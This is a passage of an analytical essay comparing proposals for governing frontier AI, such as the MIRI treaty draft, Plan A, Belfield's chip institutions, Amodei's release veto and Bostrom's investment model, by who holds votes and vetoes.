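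Under the scenario's general rule, a practice is banned everywhere when "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers it unsafe. Suppose the United States has 45% of the clout, China 35% and all other countries 20%. If the others act as a bloc, any two of the three have a majority, so the bloc is formally as powerful as the United States. If the American share rises to 51%, the United States decides alone. Nobody can measure clout that precisely, so after a close dispute each side could claim to have won.

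### When the two disagree

Under the MIRI draft, the effect of a deadlock depends on the decision. A run that needs approval can't start unless inspectors from both countries sign off. A deadlock over changing the limits leaves them as they are. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so a deadlock there would favor a government that preferred the old limits.

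Inspections are a bigger weakness. The council must agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected secret site, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory, and presumably also a finding that it had broken the treaty. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and by protecting whistleblowers.

It also lets any party act alone against a project that threatens to create superintelligence. The party should normally try sanctions first, but it could go as far as cyberattacks or military strikes. The council would review the action afterwards, and an attacker with a seat could again use its veto. A veto would protect a great power from formal condemnation but not from attack, as some Americans said of the veto in the Baruch Plan. The threat of force is quite believable against smaller states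 but much less so between two nuclear powers.

Plan A relies on a different threat. Each government could destroy the other's AI computing capacity if it was willing to lose its own in return. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response from July's online debate, argues that neither the United States nor China would accept this without knowing how they would settle disputes before reaching that point. The critic suspects the omission of such a procedure is not accidental, because any tie-breaker that suited one country would tend to be unacceptable to the other.

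One side might also be tempted to use the threat for other reasons. Suppose that losing all AI computing would reduce American strength by 30 units and Chinese strength by 10, and that each country measures its security as its own strength minus half its rival's. China's security would then rise by 15 − 10 = 5, while America's would fall by 25. China would gain from triggering the destruction even if nobody had broken a rule, and it could demand concessions in exchange for holding back. As the critic points out, missile launches are also much easier to recognise than dangerous AI research, on which experts often disagree.

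One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. The team thought that open research plus case-by-case bargaining would still be a big improvement on the present. The reply seems right about open research, which would help even if the two governments had no voting rule. It is less convincing about the mutual threat, since a government may reasonably prefer today's uncertain danger to giving its main rival a switch.

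*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes an international organisation to control compute. Its decision-making would at first be based on that of the European Coal and Steel Community, whose High Authority could bind member states by majority vote. Majority voting would break deadlocks, but the United States and China would both have to accept being outvoted on national security, which great powers have almost always refused to do.

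### Regulators at home, chips abroad

Countries could also start by regulating their own labs. Under the first of Belfield's four proposed institutions, a national regulator would eventually approve or refuse each frontier training run and each release, and a lab that didn't cooperate could not accumulate enough chips for such a run. His International AI Agency would check each country's rules, and his Secure Chips Agreement would keep advanced chips from countries that failed the check.

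In this system each regulator has a veto over the labs in its own country. If the agency copied the IAEA, a majority of its board could certify a country's rules. But the United States could still refuse a certified country an export licence, so it would keep its veto over chips whatever the board's rules were.

Belfield's fourth institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together. He thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by a single company or country. The allies' say would depend on whether the project needed new chips. If it needed American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, each of the three suppliers would have a veto and a power index of 1/3, while an ally such as Canada would have an index of 0. If the chips were already in American data centres, the United States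 could go ahead alone, with an index of 1. Allies would therefore do best to settle their voting rights before the United States had the chips it needed.

The companies' position would be similar, since only a lab that the governments couldn't replace could bargain for a seat in the partnership.

### A veto on releases

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a narrower government power, modelled on aircraft regulation. An outside tester would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could block or reverse a release based on the results. The law would have to protect labs from arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

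The lab would still decide whether to train the model. It could presumably also use a blocked model for its own research, unless the law counted internal use as deployment. Over a release, its power would depend on how closely the government had to follow the tester's advice:

| Rule | Lab's index | Government's index | Tester's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and tester must both object to block a release | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
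| Government can block a release alone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Either can block a release | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first rule best protects labs from a hostile government, and the third best protects the public from a careless tester. Amodei's wording seems closest to the second, with the tester's findings limiting the government's grounds for acting.

Who chooses the tester also matters. Amodei would allow either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes. If a lab could choose among several private testers, each would have a reason to be lenient to win the lab's business. If the government assigned the testers, this pressure would mostly disappear.

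Testers also need access. The Planned Obsolescence article describes a recent risk report on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The report came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and employs the article's author. METR had to justify its questions in advance, and the companies could redact what they shared. In METR's first embedded exercise, for three weeks one employee could not tell even his manager what he was learning. Mandatory testing could fix some of this if the law specified what testers may see and whom they may tell.

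The US government can already restrict who uses a model without such a law. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on 12 June, shortly after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amodei's rules would therefore limit the government as well as the labs, which may be part of their appeal to Anthropic after months of conflict with the Pentagon.

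Internationally, Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", so each would follow its own rules, with no joint vote and no power to veto another member's training run. The coalition could coordinate safety standards, but it is also meant to stay ahead of rivals such as China. It might reduce racing among its members while giving China another reason to race, at least until China met the conditions for joining.

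### Votes for shareholders

Under Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment model (2025), investors around the world would own shares in the companies that develop advanced AI. Share ownership and the host government's law would determine who controls those companies.

This has an advantage over the boards that divide permits. Company law normally entitles shares of the same class to equal dividends, so a majority of shareholders can't simply vote itself all the profits. Because the law settles how profits are divided, the owners can argue about other things, such as how fast the company should go.

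But shares may bring money without control. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a lab's shares, each with ten votes, and foreign investors own the other 90%, each with one vote. For every 100 shares, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%. The foreign investors receive 90% of the dividends but have a power index of zero.

Even if every share had one vote, the host government could change the law, restrict foreign ownership or stop a training run. A foreign government that bought shares would have a claim on the profits but no reliable say over safety.

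Of all the proposals, wide ownership leaves labs the most freedom, because managers could go on approving training runs as they do now. It could still weaken the race between labs a little. An investor with equal stakes in three labs gains nothing when one takes customers from another, and so has less reason to want any of them to hurry. But the labs' managers might still want to win, and wide ownership would do nothing about rivalry between states.

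### Why smaller states might join

A country with no frontier labs would give up fairly little by joining the MIRI agreement. Executive Council members would pay the regular budget, and the country could keep using existing AI. If it stayed out, it would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. The theory of free-riding suggests that penalties like these could bring in most small states, even though they would have no vote.

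Leaving the treaty would be much harder than joining it. A country would have to give a year's notice and, before it left, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after leaving, it could face attack if it appeared to be working towards superintelligence. A small state might obey these terms, but the United States seems unlikely to ship its data centres' chips abroad to comply. The draft mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, but doesn't adopt them.

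Plan A offers smaller states more. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and admits that including them isn't strictly necessary, because they can't do much with AI. The offer may not last for the same reason. In the core of a cooperative game, a player the others don't need gets nothing, so these benefits would depend on generosity or an enforceable promise. A working data centre would be worth more to such a country than a promised dividend, because the country could threaten to cut off the data centre's electricity.

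A larger group of countries might be able to demand a real vote. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers", advanced countries other than the United States and China, could probably build competitive frontier models within a few years by pooling their compute, though keeping up would take much more investment. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than those two.

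Suppose a global agreement is worth 100, the United States and China could secure 80 without the bridge powers, and the bridge powers could secure 15 alone. Leaving aside any separate deal with just one of the two great powers, a stable division gives the bridge powers between 15 and 20. If the great powers can cut off the bridge powers' chips, and so reduce what the bridge powers could secure alone to 3, a share as low as 3 becomes stable. The bridge powers' own project would be a useful bargaining tool even if they never finished it, but only while they could get chips for it.

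### Too much power for two states, or for a few firms?

The MIRI researchers accept that tracking researchers and centralizing chips could help an authoritarian government. They reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling the first superintelligence. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries. This is a reasonable answer if superintelligence is close and somebody could control it, but it doesn't explain why other countries should trust the US and Chinese governments to protect anyone's interests but their own.

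Critics of Plan A worry about surveillance. Both governments would have physical access to nearly all AI computing, and by 2040 that could include most business and private life. The plan has some privacy protections for consumers, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that nothing would force either government to keep them. The author who replied thought the alternatives would be worse for privacy, since fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of what they did. The same author said the plan could work with more private computing. Another commenter objected that two governments able to agree on Plan A could just as easily agree on a version without the protections. Cooperative game theory supports that objection, because people outside the winning coalition can't block such a change.

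Established firms could also gain from strict rules. Under the MIRI draft, a lab that had already trained a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could presumably keep selling it, while a newcomer could use no more than 10<sup>24</sup>. The incumbents would give up their future models but would no longer face the threat of new competitors. Licensing has a milder version of this problem, since a start-up might struggle to get both approval and chips. Belfield responds that a compute threshold exempts small developers, and that compliance costs little compared with a frontier run. This argument is persuasive for testing and reporting, but weaker when access to scarce chips depends on a regulator whom the incumbents know well.

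Anthropic also has a stake, since it would be subject to the rules Amodei proposes and plans to spend heavily to promote them. That is a reason to read the details carefully, but it isn't evidence that the rules are bad.

Plan A would treat incumbents much more harshly. Planned Obsolescence supports full research transparency but notes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that one aim of the plan is to spread power across more companies and countries. The labs would keep their businesses, but they would have a strong reason to fight the plan before it took effect. The MIRI researchers suggest that the US government could take over privately owned chips and compensate their owners, as the Constitution requires. Compensation might reduce opposition, but it would not give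 the owners a vote.

### Would governments agree to any of this?

Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in March 2026 that binding international coordination was close to impossible for the time being. No accord between governments since then sets a binding limit on training, which is consistent with that view. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades.

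Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared fear of AI is not enough for a deal. Two countries can want to avoid disaster and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. Plan A makes an agreement attractive to China largely by giving up American advantages, and its scenario assumes that American leaders make wise choices.

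China may not want the deal either. The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates that the United States leads by about eight months and doubts that a confident, rising power would accept such intrusive inspections to avoid falling behind. The author replies that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to agree, because the side that is behind usually wants a deal more, as in the two-bloc model. But the side that is ahead may still refuse.

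In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's six authors, defends the plan partly by arguing that none of the default paths to superintelligence is safe. If he is right, it may be worth preparing an unlikely plan in case a crisis changes what governments will accept. In the meantime, Amodei's release veto needs only one country's legislature to act, so it is the easiest of these proposals to adopt, but it is also one of those that would restrain training least.

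| Proposal | Who decides, and how | Who has a veto | What members get | What happens to outsiders | In a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | US and China, by consensus | Both | Permitted uses of AI, and assurance about rivals | No AI chips, possible sanctions or attack | Limits stay the same, and runs needing approval can't start |
| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement | National regulators, plus international certification | Each regulator at home, and chip exporters in practice | Advanced chips | No advanced chips | Without certification, no chips |
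| Allied partnership | US and allies, with companies | US, and any supplier the project can't replace | A part in the project, and chips | Separate projects, if they can get chips | US may go ahead alone if it has the chips |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders, by majority of votes | Host government, and anyone with half the votes | Dividends | No dividends | Managers carry on |
| Amodei's release veto and coalition | Each government, after outside tests | Each government, over releases in its own country | Chips and mutual defence | No chips for adversaries | Labs can still train, and each state follows its own rules |
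| Plan A | US and China, by bargaining | Both in practice | Data centres, access to AI and a share of wealth | Chips only for licensed buyers | More bargaining, then the threat to destroy compute |
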